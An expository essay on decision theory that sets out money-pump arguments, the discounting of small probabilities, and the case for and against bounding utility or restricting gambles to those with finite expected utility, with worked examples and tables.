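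In the standard money pump, the devil offers the agent ticket 2,301 in exchange for its year, then ticket 2,302 for ticket 2,301, and finally the year minus one day for ticket 2,302. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with one day less than it started with. But this doesn't work if the agent knows all three offers in advance. It foresees that it would accept the last offer, so it refuses the second and keeps ticket 2,301, which it prefers to the original year.

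*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes another version that does work against an agent with foresight. The devil makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | What it expects if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the sure year minus one day | ticket 2,302 |
| 2 | ticket 2,302 | ticket 2,301 |
| 3 | ticket 2,301 | the sure year |

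The agent reasons backwards from the third offer. It would accept that offer, because it prefers ticket 2,301 to the sure year. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to ticket 2,301, so it would accept ticket 2,302 instead. Refusing the first offer would then lead to ticket 2,302. The agent would rather lose a day of the year than hold that ticket, so it accepts the first offer, although it could have kept the whole year by refusing all three.

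The agent could try to avoid this by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson replies that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it. When the third offer comes, the agent still prefers ticket 2,301 to the year, as it did when it made the plan.

This argument is stronger than the similar one against unbounded utility, in which Lin pays for a trip to exchange her St Petersburg ticket and then always refuses to trade. Lin is certain to lose only because the game has infinitely many possible results, while the pump against cyclic preferences needs just three finite gambles. It is also harder to excuse Gustafsson's agent by judging each of its choices separately. Lin's preference between the tickets changes when she learns a result, but Gustafsson's agent has the same preferences throughout and knows in advance everything that will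 happen, so its earlier and later selves should be able to coordinate.

Both arguments assume that an agent should consider only the options still open to it. Anyone who rejects this assumption to defend cyclic preferences can defend Lin in the same way. Those who accept it need another reason to excuse her, such as a general distrust of infinite cases. This distrust comes partly from cases like Satan's apple, where an infinite series of attractive offers seems able to ruin any agent. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight would refuse the first offer if it expected to accept all the others, so rationality can't require it to accept them all.

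### Refusing to choose in advance

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) adds a fourth option to the trilemma, which is to reject formal approaches to decisions. He thinks formal decision theory is a model of rational choice and, like any model, has a limited range. Physicists use both quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and many decision theorists already accept that their theory breaks down for the St Petersburg game. He thinks people can reasonably ignore the theory's recommendations when probabilities are small enough, though there is no precise threshold.

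In the comments on this blog post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that any complete theory of decision, formal or not, is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replied that he would take the ten-year ticket but not one for 10^500 years, and that nobody needs to commit in advance to obeying transitivity without exception. He added that the devil actually appearing would upset so many of his assumptions that he can't say now what he ought to do.

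Chappell is right that ranking the tickets informally doesn't avoid the problem, because the proof depends only on the agent's ranking, not on whether the agent uses a formula to produce it. A person who will never meet the devil can reasonably leave the question open, but doing so doesn't help decide what an agent's preferences should be, because it leaves out the disputed cases.

### Ignoring small chances

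Nicolas Bernoulli proposed a simpler answer in a 1714 letter quoted by Beckstead and Thomas: "cases that have a very small probability must be neglected". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea through Daniel Bernoulli, d'Alembert, the naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Émile Borel to present-day philosophers including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, who named it Nicolausian discounting.

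Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below some threshold prevents recklessness, but it violates both independence and dominance. Suppose the threshold is one in a thousand, and the agent treats any less probable outcome as if it were the baseline outcome.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Value with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of utility 200 | 2 | 2 |
| utility 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
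| 5% chance of playing the first gamble | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5% chance of getting utility 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The agent prefers the first gamble to the second, but prefers a 5% chance of the second to a 5% chance of the first. The preference reverses because a 5% chance of a 1% chance is one in 2,000, which is below the threshold.

An agent like this will give up some utility to avoid an offer that it could refuse. Suppose it has a 5% chance of getting utility 1, and knows that if it wins, someone will offer to exchange the prize for a 1% chance of utility 200. If it won, it would accept, because 1% is above the threshold. But before it knows whether it has won, it sees that this plan gives it only a 1-in-2,000 chance of utility 200, which it counts as worthless, so it will give up a little utility to have the offer withdrawn. Kosonen (2022) considers several money pumps against discounting and finds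 that one based on independence is especially difficult to answer.

Ignoring tiny probabilities fails as a rule when every outcome is improbable. Pruss (2022) describes a game that picks a whole number from −1 to some large N at random and pays that many dollars. If N is 2,000, the player can lose at most $1 and wins $999.50 on average. But each result has a probability of 1 in 2,002, so an agent who ignores probabilities that small ignores every result. If the game paid an extra $10 whatever the result, the agent would still prefer a sure $1, even though the game would always pay at least $9.

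The rule also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more happy years. Described that way, the ten years have a probability of 1/2, but they could go in countless slightly different ways, each too improbable to count.

### Discounting the tails

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring extreme results instead of improbable ones. A payoff is in the right tail of a gamble if the chance of getting that payoff or a better one is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of getting that payoff or a worse one is below it. The agent compares gambles by their average value when the payoff is in neither tail, and considers the tails only to break ties. (A payoff at the edge of a tail counts partly as extreme and partly as normal.)

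With a threshold of one in a thousand, this removes little more than the two highest and two lowest results from Pruss's game, and the average is still $999.50. The rule satisfies dominance. It also makes the St Petersburg gamble X worth only about 10, so neither Menger's result nor Arrow's theorem applies. An agent who follows the rule can therefore believe there is no limit to how good outcomes can be and still avoid both results. But the agent isn't reckless, so it no longer has unbounded utility. It also violates independence, because it ranks the two 5% gambles in the table in the same order as before.

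The agent is still timid, and extremely so. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any positive payoff with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as any payoff, however large, with a probability just below it. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single good life with a probability a trillionth of a percent above it. The agent also prefers a vast catastrophe with a probability just below the threshold to a minor harm with a probability just above it.

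Tail discounting doesn't rule out long shots either. If the agent values every extra year of life equally, a threshold of one in a thousand lets it make 6,904 trades with the devil. By the time it refuses to trade further, whatever he offers, its chance of surviving is only about one in a thousand. With a threshold of one in a million, it makes 13,808 trades. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with a threshold of 0.00001. The agent would give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of something large enough, which is hardly more sensible than giving it up for a 0.00001 chance. They see no way to set the threshold so that it excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else, though they allow that a vague threshold might reduce the problem.

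Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every other precise version either favours tiny chances of enormous payoffs in much the same way as unbounded utility or leads to cyclic preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context. A timid agent that wants to keep transitivity, independence and the other two axioms for finite gambles must maximize expected utility with a ceiling on the utility of outcomes.

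## The case for bounding utility, and what it costs

An agent whose utility is bounded above and below can keep every axiom discussed so far. Suppose every outcome has a utility between −M and M. Every gamble then has an expected utility in that range, even if it has infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent that ranks all gambles by expected utility has complete and transitive preferences, because any two numbers can be compared and "greater than" is transitive.

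### How the axioms fit together again

The value of a mixture, finite or infinite, is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Improving any part that has positive probability therefore improves the whole, which gives independence, countable independence and dominance. Savage's seventh postulate holds because an average is never higher than all the values it averages.

Both continuity axioms also hold, because a small enough chance can't change a gamble's value much. Suppose option a is better than option b by an amount d. Changing what either option gives on an event of probability ε changes its value by at most 2Mε, so the preference can't reverse if ε is below d/(2M).

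Menger's construction fails if utility has a ceiling, because it needs prizes whose utility grows without limit. If a ceiling of 2ᵐ limits the prizes of X, each of the first m tosses adds 1 to the gamble's value, and all the later tosses together add 1. With a ceiling of 2³³², just under 10¹⁰⁰, the gamble is worth only 333.

The ceiling also helps Lin, who paid for a trip to trade her St Petersburg ticket and then always refused to trade. Suppose her utility for winning w dollars is w/(w + 1000) instead of w. Her ticket is then worth about $9.56 to her. Trading brings her at least $52 after the fare, whatever the other ticket has won, so she trades as she planned.

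### Squeezing the scale

An agent can bound its utility function without changing how it ranks sure outcomes. It can replace any unbounded utility function u with arctan u, which always rises with u but never reaches π/2, or about 1.571. Utilities of 1, 10 and 100 become 0.785, 1.471 and 1.561.

The ranking of gambles does change. Under the old function, an even chance of utility 10, with O otherwise, is worth 5, so the agent prefers it to a sure 1. Under the new one, the gamble is worth 0.736 and the sure 1 is worth 0.785, so the agent prefers the sure 1. Using arctan(u/1,000,000) instead would leave this choice and most everyday choices unchanged, and would change the agent's behaviour only when the stakes approach a million.

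An agent that believes goodness has no limit but still has bounded utility shows what Beckstead and Thomas call "pure" risk aversion, meaning risk aversion about value itself rather than about years or money. They add that ordinary risk aversion isn't enough to make utility bounded. An agent with logarithmic utility, for example, is risk-averse at every level of wealth, yet its utility has no upper bound.

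### Who has argued for a ceiling

*The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* lists Menger and the economists Robert Aumann, Paul Samuelson and William Vickrey among those who required utility to have finite bounds. Menger based this requirement on how normal people behave, while Savage's axioms turned out to imply it. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow wrote that utility should be bounded "since such an assumption is needed to avoid" the paradox.

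Arrow's reason is weak on its own. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* objects that anyone who prefers Savage's axioms because they imply bounded utility needs some other reason to want utility bounded, or the argument is circular. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Savage, who chose his axioms while believing that they allowed unbounded utility. It also doesn't apply to an argument for countable independence that is based on the value of free information and makes no reference to a bound.

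Russell and Isaacs, who give that argument, call most of the other arguments for bounded utility "generally underwhelming". They say that even if real people have limited aims, a merely possible person might not, and decision theory should cover that person too. Mathematical convenience is also not a reason for anyone to change their preferences.

### Staking a long and happy life

Aumann argued against unbounded utility by comparing a guaranteed long and happy life with a gamble that leads to either a prize or immediate death. If someone's utility is unbounded, then however small the chance of winning, even one in a trillion, some prize is good enough that they should take the gamble. Aumann thought that when the chance is small enough, no prize could justify it. The argument needs only one sure outcome and one gamble with two outcomes, so refusing to consider gambles with infinitely many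 outcomes doesn't answer it.

Aumann answered the objection that no such prizes exist because nobody can usefully spend a trillion times as much money. In a 1977 paper on the St Petersburg paradox, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wrote that a prize might be "some kind of open-ended activity" leading to sensations the person has never had. His examples include entering a monastery, climbing a mountain and doing research that might have spectacular results. If even prizes like these can't justify the gamble, the limit must lie in the person's utility and not in the supply of goods.

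The opposite intuition is just as strong when the stake is small. Russell and Isaacs repeat an example from Arntzenius and colleagues in which Methuselah says he would pay a dollar for any chance above zero of living longer, provided the number of extra years is large enough. This preference seems sensible. But if a long and happy life is worth some finite number of dollars to him, expected utility theory does not let him hold this preference and also share Aumann's refusal. Suppose the life is worth a billion dollars. Methuselah would pay one dollar for a one-in-10²¹ chance of enough extra years, so he must also give up that life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the same prize. The same calculation works for any smaller chance.

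One of the two intuitions must therefore be wrong. Aumann's seems more reliable, because most people can imagine losing their life much better than they can imagine odds of one in 10²¹. Still, a ceiling on utility requires Methuselah to keep his dollar once the odds are poor enough, however long a life he is offered, and it is hard to see why spending it would be irrational.

Unbounded utility has worse consequences if an infinitely good outcome is possible. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who would give up any finite number of happy years for a tiny chance of enough extra ones. Living for ever is better than any finite life, so this person must also prefer the same tiny chance of living for ever to the finite years. This holds for every chance above zero, so they would take the finite years only if they were certain that eternal life is impossible. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity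 obsession. An agent with bounded utility avoids it as long as eternal life has a finite utility.

### Infinite value with a ceiling on every level

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, showed that countable independence can hold without a single ceiling on utility. A ceiling on each level of a lexical ranking is enough, so some outcomes can be infinitely better than others.

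For example, an agent might assign the pair (1, 0) to eternal life and the pair (0, w/(w + 1000)) to a finite life of w years. It averages each number over a gamble's possible outcomes, then compares gambles by the first average and uses the second only to break ties.

| Gamble | First average | Second average |
|---|---|---|
| a one-in-a-billion chance of eternal life, death otherwise | 0.000000001 | 0 |
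| a million years for certain | 0 | 0.999001 |
| 1,000 years for certain | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent prefers the first gamble to the second and the second to the third. Each column has an upper bound, so the agent satisfies countable independence and never faces a gamble that is better than all of its outcomes.

The sequences can be longer than an ordinary endless list. Russell and Isaacs imagine someone who cares about each future Monday more than any later one, and who considers Tuesdays only if every Monday is equal. Next Tuesday then ranks below infinitely many Mondays. The reverse arrangement, in which importance keeps rising without end, is impossible. If each outcome on an infinite list were infinitely better than the one before, a gamble giving each of them some chance would be better than every one of them, and X's problem would return.

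Russell and Isaacs also prove that countable independence is equivalent to being able to add, for every gamble, an outcome exactly as good as that gamble without changing the rest of the agent's ranking. The lexical rankings meet this condition, but X does not, because any outcome we could add would be too good or too bad to match it.

Russell and Isaacs therefore think the usual conclusion, that utility must be a bounded number, goes slightly too far. It also requires Archimedean continuity, and they see little reason for this axiom except that it makes the mathematics easier. However, the agent in the table would give up a sure million years for a one-in-a-billion chance of eternal life. This is infinity obsession again, so anyone who wants to bound utility for Aumann's reason also needs the Archimedean axiom.

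### Refusing any further improvement

The simplest drawback of bounding utility is that at some point no improvement is worth a small risk. An agent whose utility for x years of life is x/(x + 1000) prefers a certain million years to a 0.999 chance of any longer life, for the same reason that it stopped after six trades with the devil.

Beckstead and Thomas answer the defence that a million years is a great deal to lose with a case in which the possible loss is small. A machine will save 1,000 lives if someone draws the winning ticket in a raffle, which has a probability of 0.1. An engineer offers to redesign it to save 10,000 lives, but the new machine has a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. The next design saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs. Each redesign saves ten times as many lives if there is no fault and one fewer life if there is.

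After 1,000 redesigns, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 0.099 and none if the fault occurs. If an agent has transitive preferences and prefers the original machine to this one, it must reject at least one redesign. At that step, it gives up a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer person.

Strange results can arise even without tiny probabilities. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, a fair coin flip leads to either a very long happy life or a short period of misery.

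| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the other 70 orders of magnitude add less utility than one second of misery takes away, so A is better. Whether it is close enough depends on the utility function. With x/(x + 1000), and a second of misery as bad as a second of happiness is good, the agent would still choose B. It would accept up to about 53 extra minutes of misery on tails in return for the longer life on heads. The life in option A would have to last about 30 trillion years for one extra second of misery to make A better. Every bounded utility function that treats misery as a loss has some length of life beyond which no extension is worth a second of misery, and moving the ceiling only changes that length.

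### Distant galaxies and doubtful histories

Bounded utility poses a further problem for a moral agent that cares about everyone's lives, because total utility may already be near its upper bound for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Beckstead and Thomas describe two plans for creating happy lives in our galaxy. In their example, chance determines whether another galaxy, which we cannot affect, contains n happy lives.

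| Probability | Lives in the other galaxy | Lives created by plan 1 | Lives created by plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | n | 0 | N |
| q | 0 | n | 0 |
| the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

N is a trillion times n, and p is more than a trillion times q, so plan 2 creates a trillion times as many lives as plan 1, with more than a trillion times the probability. An agent with bounded utility can still prefer plan 1, even though plan 2 seems obviously better. Plan 2 creates its lives only when the other galaxy is already full of happy lives, and if n is large enough, total utility is then so near its ceiling that adding N lives is almost worthless. For example, if the agent's utility for L lives is L/(L + 1000), n is 10¹⁷, and p is ten trillion times q, plan 1 is about ten times as valuable as plan 2.

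A related complaint, the Egyptology objection, is that a ceiling on utility could mean people need to know how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. An agent could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference its own actions make. Beckstead and Thomas mention this option and cite other philosophers' objections to it. They also point out that unaffected lives nearby would have the same influence, so the distance only makes the example vivid.

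Their next case shows that a ceiling on utility can encourage long shots. The people of Utopia live extremely well. Their historians have good evidence that past generations did too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the accepted history is true. The other would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

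Suppose the total good in the world is 10⁹ units if the history is true and 1,000 if it isn't, and the chance of a conspiracy is one in a million. With utility g/(g + 1000) for g units of good, adding 1,000 units if the history is true raises utility by about 10⁻¹². Adding one unit if it's false raises utility by about 0.00025, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after multiplying by the chance of a conspiracy. A policy that does the latter has about 250 times the expected benefit of one that does the former. An agent with bounded utility may therefore devote itself to an improbable scenario because only there can it still raise utility much.

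A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post that defends bounded utility, points out that bounding the utility of total welfare can also conflict with what is better for each person. Suppose an agent can either give a million people one unit of welfare each for certain or toss a coin that gives everyone either three units or nothing. If average welfare is the right measure of how good a gamble is for a person, the coin toss is better for everyone, with an average of 1.5 units each. But an agent whose utility is g/(g + 1000), where g is total welfare, chooses the sure option, because its utility is 0.999 and the coin toss's average utility is only 0.4998.

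These cases depend on applying the ceiling to a total. The agent could instead give each later or more distant good a smaller weight, so that the weights have a finite sum. Good things elsewhere would then have no effect on the value of good things here. But this approach is open to an objection from Vann McGee, quoted by Russell and Isaacs. McGee argues that if utility is bounded, there must be some future date so late that a person should trade a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today.

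Russell and Isaacs note that McGee assumes a Snickers bar adds the same utility whatever else the person's life contains. The assumption holds if the agent gives each later good less weight, but not if the agent compresses the total into a bounded range. Compression preserves the order of totals, so adding a thousand happy years is still better than adding a Snickers bar. An agent with bounded utility can therefore avoid either the Snickers trade or the dependence on distant galaxies, but avoiding one tends to lead to the other.

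### A floor on badness

The axioms also require a lower bound on utility, because a version of X with losses in place of gains creates the same problem for an agent whose utility is unbounded below. Apart from the axioms, the case for a lower bound is much weaker than the case for an upper one. People can grow tired of pleasure or run out of things to want, which gives some support to an upper bound on the value of a longer life. Nothing similar seems true of pain. Beckstead and Thomas say that extra years of a bad life do not appear to become less bad as they accumulate.

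A floor on utility also makes an agent take terrible risks. Suppose the utility of x years of suffering is −x/(x + 1000). A million years of suffering for certain has utility −0.999001, while a 0.999 chance of any longer period has a utility above −0.999. The agent therefore prefers a 99.9% chance of suffering for 10^50,000 years to a million years for certain, because the gamble offers one chance in a thousand of avoiding suffering entirely. Beckstead and Thomas find this extreme risk-seeking even harder to accept than the extreme caution that comes with a ceiling.

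The agent could set the floor so low that it rarely affects a choice, but this only moves the problem to larger amounts of suffering. It could also put the prevention of suffering on a higher level than happiness, as Russell's theorem allows, but that level would still need a floor, so the same gamble would reappear. Someone who finds a floor intolerable has to give up one of the axioms, even if they accept a ceiling.

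### Is the utility function up for grabs?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects changing one's values to satisfy an axiom. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he responds to McGee's argument that agents with unbounded utility will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. "The utility function is not up for grabs", he writes, and he says he loves life "without limit or upper bound". If a decision method leads someone with these values to a sure loss, he thinks they should replace the method. Changing the values would be like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that a favourite theory no longer looks bad.

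He illustrates his preferences with a choice between two gambles. The first gives an 80.0001% chance of living N years. The second gives an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) years. He says he would not prefer the first for any finite N, and that this is enough to show that his utility is unbounded.

It isn't quite enough. Suppose the utility of a finite life rises towards a limit L as its length increases. If living for ever has utility L, the first gamble becomes better when N is large enough, as Yudkowsky says. But if the utility of living for ever exceeds L by at least 1/800,000 of the difference between L and the utility of a googolplex years, the second gamble is better for every N. Someone with bounded utility can therefore share the preference he describes.

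Suppose his utility for finite lives has no upper bound. He prefers living for ever to every finite life, so its utility would have to be higher than every number. No ordinary utility function can then represent his preferences, and he is committed to infinity obsession.

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, utilities summarise an agent's preferences between gambles and exist only if those preferences satisfy the theory's axioms. A love of life without limit, understood as always preferring a longer life to a shorter one, is compatible with bounded utility. Unbounded utility also implies something about how much risk the agent would take for a longer life, and this conflicts with the axioms. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could equally insist that their preferences are not up for grabs, but they would still have no utility function.

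This reply only partly succeeds, because the two cases differ. Cyclic preferences already conflict with the axioms for finite gambles, whereas an agent with unbounded utility can rank every finite gamble consistently and so has a utility function for them. But it can't rank all infinite gambles in a way that satisfies the other axioms. Yudkowsky is right that this alone doesn't show that the values must change rather than the axioms, but he can't settle the matter by declaring the values fixed. His confidence that he would take ever smaller chances of ever longer lives is an intuition about gambles, as are dominance and countable independence, and it may be the mistaken one.

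### Where to put the ceiling

The axioms require utility to have an upper bound but don't determine where it lies. Its numerical value is arbitrary because the unit of utility is, but how far it lies above the utility of ordinary goods matters. If x years of life have utility x/(x + K), a larger K puts the utility of any given lifespan further below the bound of 1. Two kinds of choice show the effect.

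| K, in years | Chance of a longer life that must be exceeded to justify staking a sure 50 years | Sure life beyond which no prize justifies a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 9,990 years |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 999,000 years |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 999 million years |
| 10³⁰ | about 1 in 2 × 10²⁸ | about 10³³ years |

Every bound in the table satisfies the axioms. Under each one, some chances are too small for the agent to stake a happy life on, as Aumann's argument requires. But with K = 10³⁰ the agent would still stake one on a one-in-10²⁸ chance, so anyone who finds that absurd will favour the lower bounds in the upper rows. The problems Beckstead and Thomas describe count against those rows, because there the agent becomes extremely cautious after a mere ten thousand or million years.

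Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* similarly objects that a ceiling at some practical figure seems to overlook how large the stakes are, while a ceiling at an unimaginable figure makes no practical difference. The reply is that the ceiling should be somewhat above the best future one can hope for humanity. This would satisfy the axioms, but it would leave ordinary people willing to take enormous risks with ordinary lives.

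Introspection is one possible guide to whether utility is bounded. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports that when its author imagines a utopia and tries to improve it, each change seems to matter less, as though the world were approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would never have this experience, because another paper clip would always help as much as the last. In 1728, Cramer gave a similar reason for his own ceiling on utility. He thought 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure than 10 million, since the smaller sum already satisfied every desire a sensible person could have.

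Introspection is better evidence that utility has a limit than of where that limit is. The feeling that a utopia cannot get much better may come from a failure of imagination, and people are known to be bad at sensing the difference between large numbers. Cramer's reason is also about what one person can buy, so it sets no limit on the value of saving other people's lives, because the last person saved needs saving as much as the first.

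A more direct method is to ask which gambles the agent would refuse. If it would not give up a guaranteed good B for a chance p of any prize, however good, with O otherwise, its ceiling is at most u(B)/p. Suppose someone would exchange fifty more years of life for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a good enough prize, but not for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize. Their ceiling is then between a thousand and a million times the utility of those years. These refusals are the most relevant evidence for where the ceiling lies, because they express the attitudes to risk that the ceiling is supposed to represent.

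The method gives a range rather than a precise figure, because few people can say whether they would refuse at one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. It can also give inconsistent answers. Methuselah's willingness to spend a dollar on any chance of a longer life implies that his utility has no ceiling, but if he also refused to stake his life on a tiny chance, that would imply a ceiling. An agent with both preferences must give one up, and the axioms do not determine which.

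## The case for keeping unbounded utility and restricting the gambles

An agent that wants its utility to be unbounded above and below can reject the availability premise, which is that X and chances of X are among the options. This is the only premise in the argument from Archimedean continuity that does not concern how to rank options. The proofs from monotone continuity, Savage's seventh postulate and countable independence also need X or a gamble built like it. If a theory of choice covers only gambles with finite expected utility, none of these proofs applies.

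### Which gambles remain

When a gamble has both good and bad outcomes, the usual requirement is that the sum of its probability-weighted utilities stay finite even when every negative utility counts as positive. A gamble that meets this requirement is admissible. This is because a gamble's outcomes come in no particular order, and the gamble with utilities 1, −2, 7, −14 and so on seemed to be worth 0 or 1 depending on how one grouped its outcomes. For that gamble, the sum becomes 1/2 + 1/2 + 7/8 + 7/8 + …, which is infinite, so the gamble is inadmissible.

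Every finite gamble is admissible, and so are many infinite ones. An investor who values each euro equally may expect a return that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The return has no upper or lower limit, but very large gains and losses are so improbable that the average is finite. Wakker gives normal distributions as an example of what a theory should handle, and a theory that covered only finite gambles would exclude them.

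Mixing two admissible gambles always produces another admissible gamble. Suppose the absolute values of the utilities average 3 in one gamble and 5 in the other. A mixture that picks the first gamble with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 has an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The same calculation gives a finite result for any two finite averages and any proportions, and repeating it covers mixtures of any finite number of gambles.

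An agent that ranks admissible gambles by expected utility satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, whether or not its utility has a ceiling. Completeness, transitivity and independence hold for the same reasons as with bounded utility. For continuity, let A, B and C have values a, b and c, with a the highest and c the lowest. A chance p of A, with C otherwise, is worth c + p(a − c). This is less than b whenever p is below

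(b − c)/(a − c),

and more than b whenever p is above it. The fraction is greater than zero because a is finite. If X took the place of A, the denominator would be infinite and no chance would be small enough.

Monotone continuity holds too. For example, a gamble that gives utility 1.5ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n has expected utility 3. Raising its first prize by 1 increases this to 3.5. Replacing every prize after toss n with O then lowers it by 3 × 0.75ⁿ. This is less than 0.5 once n is at least 7, so the improved gamble is still better than the original even with those prizes replaced.

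Countable independence holds only for admissible mixtures. The value of an admissible infinite mixture is the weighted sum of the values of its parts, so improving the parts improves the whole. But a mixture of admissible outcomes may not be admissible itself. The sure outcomes with utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on are all admissible, but mixing them in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives X, which is not. Christiano's gamble Z, which seemed to be better than itself, is also excluded because it has infinite expected utility for any agent that averages utilities.

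The restriction doesn't help against the arguments that use only finite gambles, such as those from continuity under limits, the devil's offers and Aumann's refusal to stake a long and happy life.

### Ryan, Arrow and gambles with a finite mean

In 1974, Terence Ryan complained that a ceiling on utility rules out many functions that are useful for applying expected utility theory. The passage that Peters quotes mentions polynomials as well as the logarithm. Arrow responded in the same issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

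One way to keep convenient unbounded utility functions is to restrict the gambles instead. Wakker, who credits the observation to Ryan and also refers readers to Arrow's response, notes that a gamble's expected utility is finite if its outcomes are amounts from zero upwards, its mean is finite in units (not in utility), and utility is increasing and concave. Concave means that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before, and economists call an agent with such a utility function risk-averse.

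The proof is short. Let m be the gamble's mean, and draw the straight line that touches the graph of u at m. A concave graph never rises above such a line, so if the line has slope s,

u(w) ≤ u(m) + s(w − m)

for every amount w. Now average both sides over the gamble's outcomes. The average of w is m, so the last term disappears, and the expected utility is at most u(m). It is also at least u(0), because no outcome is below zero and utility is increasing. The expected utility therefore lies between two finite numbers.

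The table applies this to coin games with different prizes. Square-root utility is concave and meets the conditions. The function w² is increasing but not concave, because each extra unit adds more utility than the last.

| Prize if the first head comes on toss n | Mean prize | Expected utility with √w | Expected utility with w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 2 | 1.35 | 6 |
| 1.9ⁿ | 19 | 2.2 | infinite |
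| 2ⁿ | infinite | 2.4 | infinite |
| 4ⁿ | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With square-root utility, the game with prizes of 1.9ⁿ has an expected utility of 2.2, well below √19, or about 4.4. The game with prizes of 4ⁿ has infinite expected utility. A finite mean is sufficient for finite expected utility but not necessary, since the original St Petersburg game, with prizes of 2ⁿ, has an infinite mean but a finite expected utility.

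The last column shows that a finite mean does not guarantee finite expected utility for every polynomial utility function. If an agent's utility is w², the average of w² must also be finite, and the same holds for higher powers of w. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018), which cites both Ryan and Arrow, considers utility functions that grow no faster than some power of w. Their expected value is finite for any gamble in which the averages of w, w², w³ and all higher powers are finite, such as the game that pays n units.

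The proof also requires utility to be finite at zero wealth. Ryan's first example, the logarithm, fails this condition because it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The earlier game that shrinks a fortune by a factor of e to the power 2ⁿ has a finite mean, since nobody can end up with more than they started with, but its expected logarithmic utility is minus infinity. The result holds for the logarithm if the agent always keeps at least some fixed positive amount, however small. Replacing log w with log(1 + w) also works.

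If losses have no limit, risk aversion makes things worse. Consider an agent that loses n coins if the first head comes on toss n, so that its average loss is 2 coins. Economists often use the function −e^(−aw), where w is the gain or loss and a measures how risk-averse the agent is. A loss of n coins has utility −e^(an), and the expected utility is

−(eᵃ/2 + (eᵃ/2)² + (eᵃ/2)³ + …).

This is minus infinity if a is about 0.69 or more, so a sufficiently cautious agent can't assign a value even to this fairly ordinary gamble. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) warns that expected utility with risk aversion may be no use for comparing losses whose mean is infinite. This is because utility falls at least as fast as the straight line in the proof, so an infinite mean loss makes expected utility minus infinity.

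Despite these limits, the finite-mean condition is easier to apply than the general definition of an admissible gamble. Calculating a gamble's mean doesn't require knowing the agent's exact utility function, and the same test works for every risk-averse agent with finite utility at zero. This answers Ryan's complaint for economists who study wages or insurance against limited losses. The condition is less useful when outcomes have no natural unit, because there is then no mean to calculate.

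### Axioms that leave utility without a ceiling

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utility over admissible gambles, but they don't require the agent to rank gambles with infinitely many prizes by expected utility. For example, an agent could value the gamble with prizes of 1.5ⁿ at 5 instead of its expected utility of 3 without violating any of the four axioms. A full theory needs another axiom that connects infinite gambles to finite ones without requiring utility to be bounded.

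Fishburn's 1975 axioms, which keep every expected utility finite, apply to any set of gambles that contains all mixtures of its members. They are necessary and sufficient for ranking those gambles by expected utility. According to Wakker, Fishburn responded to Ryan and Arrow in 1976 by restating his axioms for the case they had discussed, in which outcomes are amounts of money and more is better.

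DeGroot had taken a simpler approach in 1970. He first derived utilities from preferences over bounded gambles, then used those utilities to pick out the gambles with finite expected utility. Wakker objects that this defines the theory's scope by a calculation rather than by the agent's preferences, so nobody could test the conditions directly by observing choices.

Savage's framework was harder to extend because it treats every assignment of outcomes to states as an option. Toulet's 1986 paper *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* keeps Savage's approach but drops the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of options, which allows unbounded utility. Wakker finds several problems in the details. For example, Toulet does not define precisely which options the agent can compare, and the theory has trouble when utility is unbounded both above and below.

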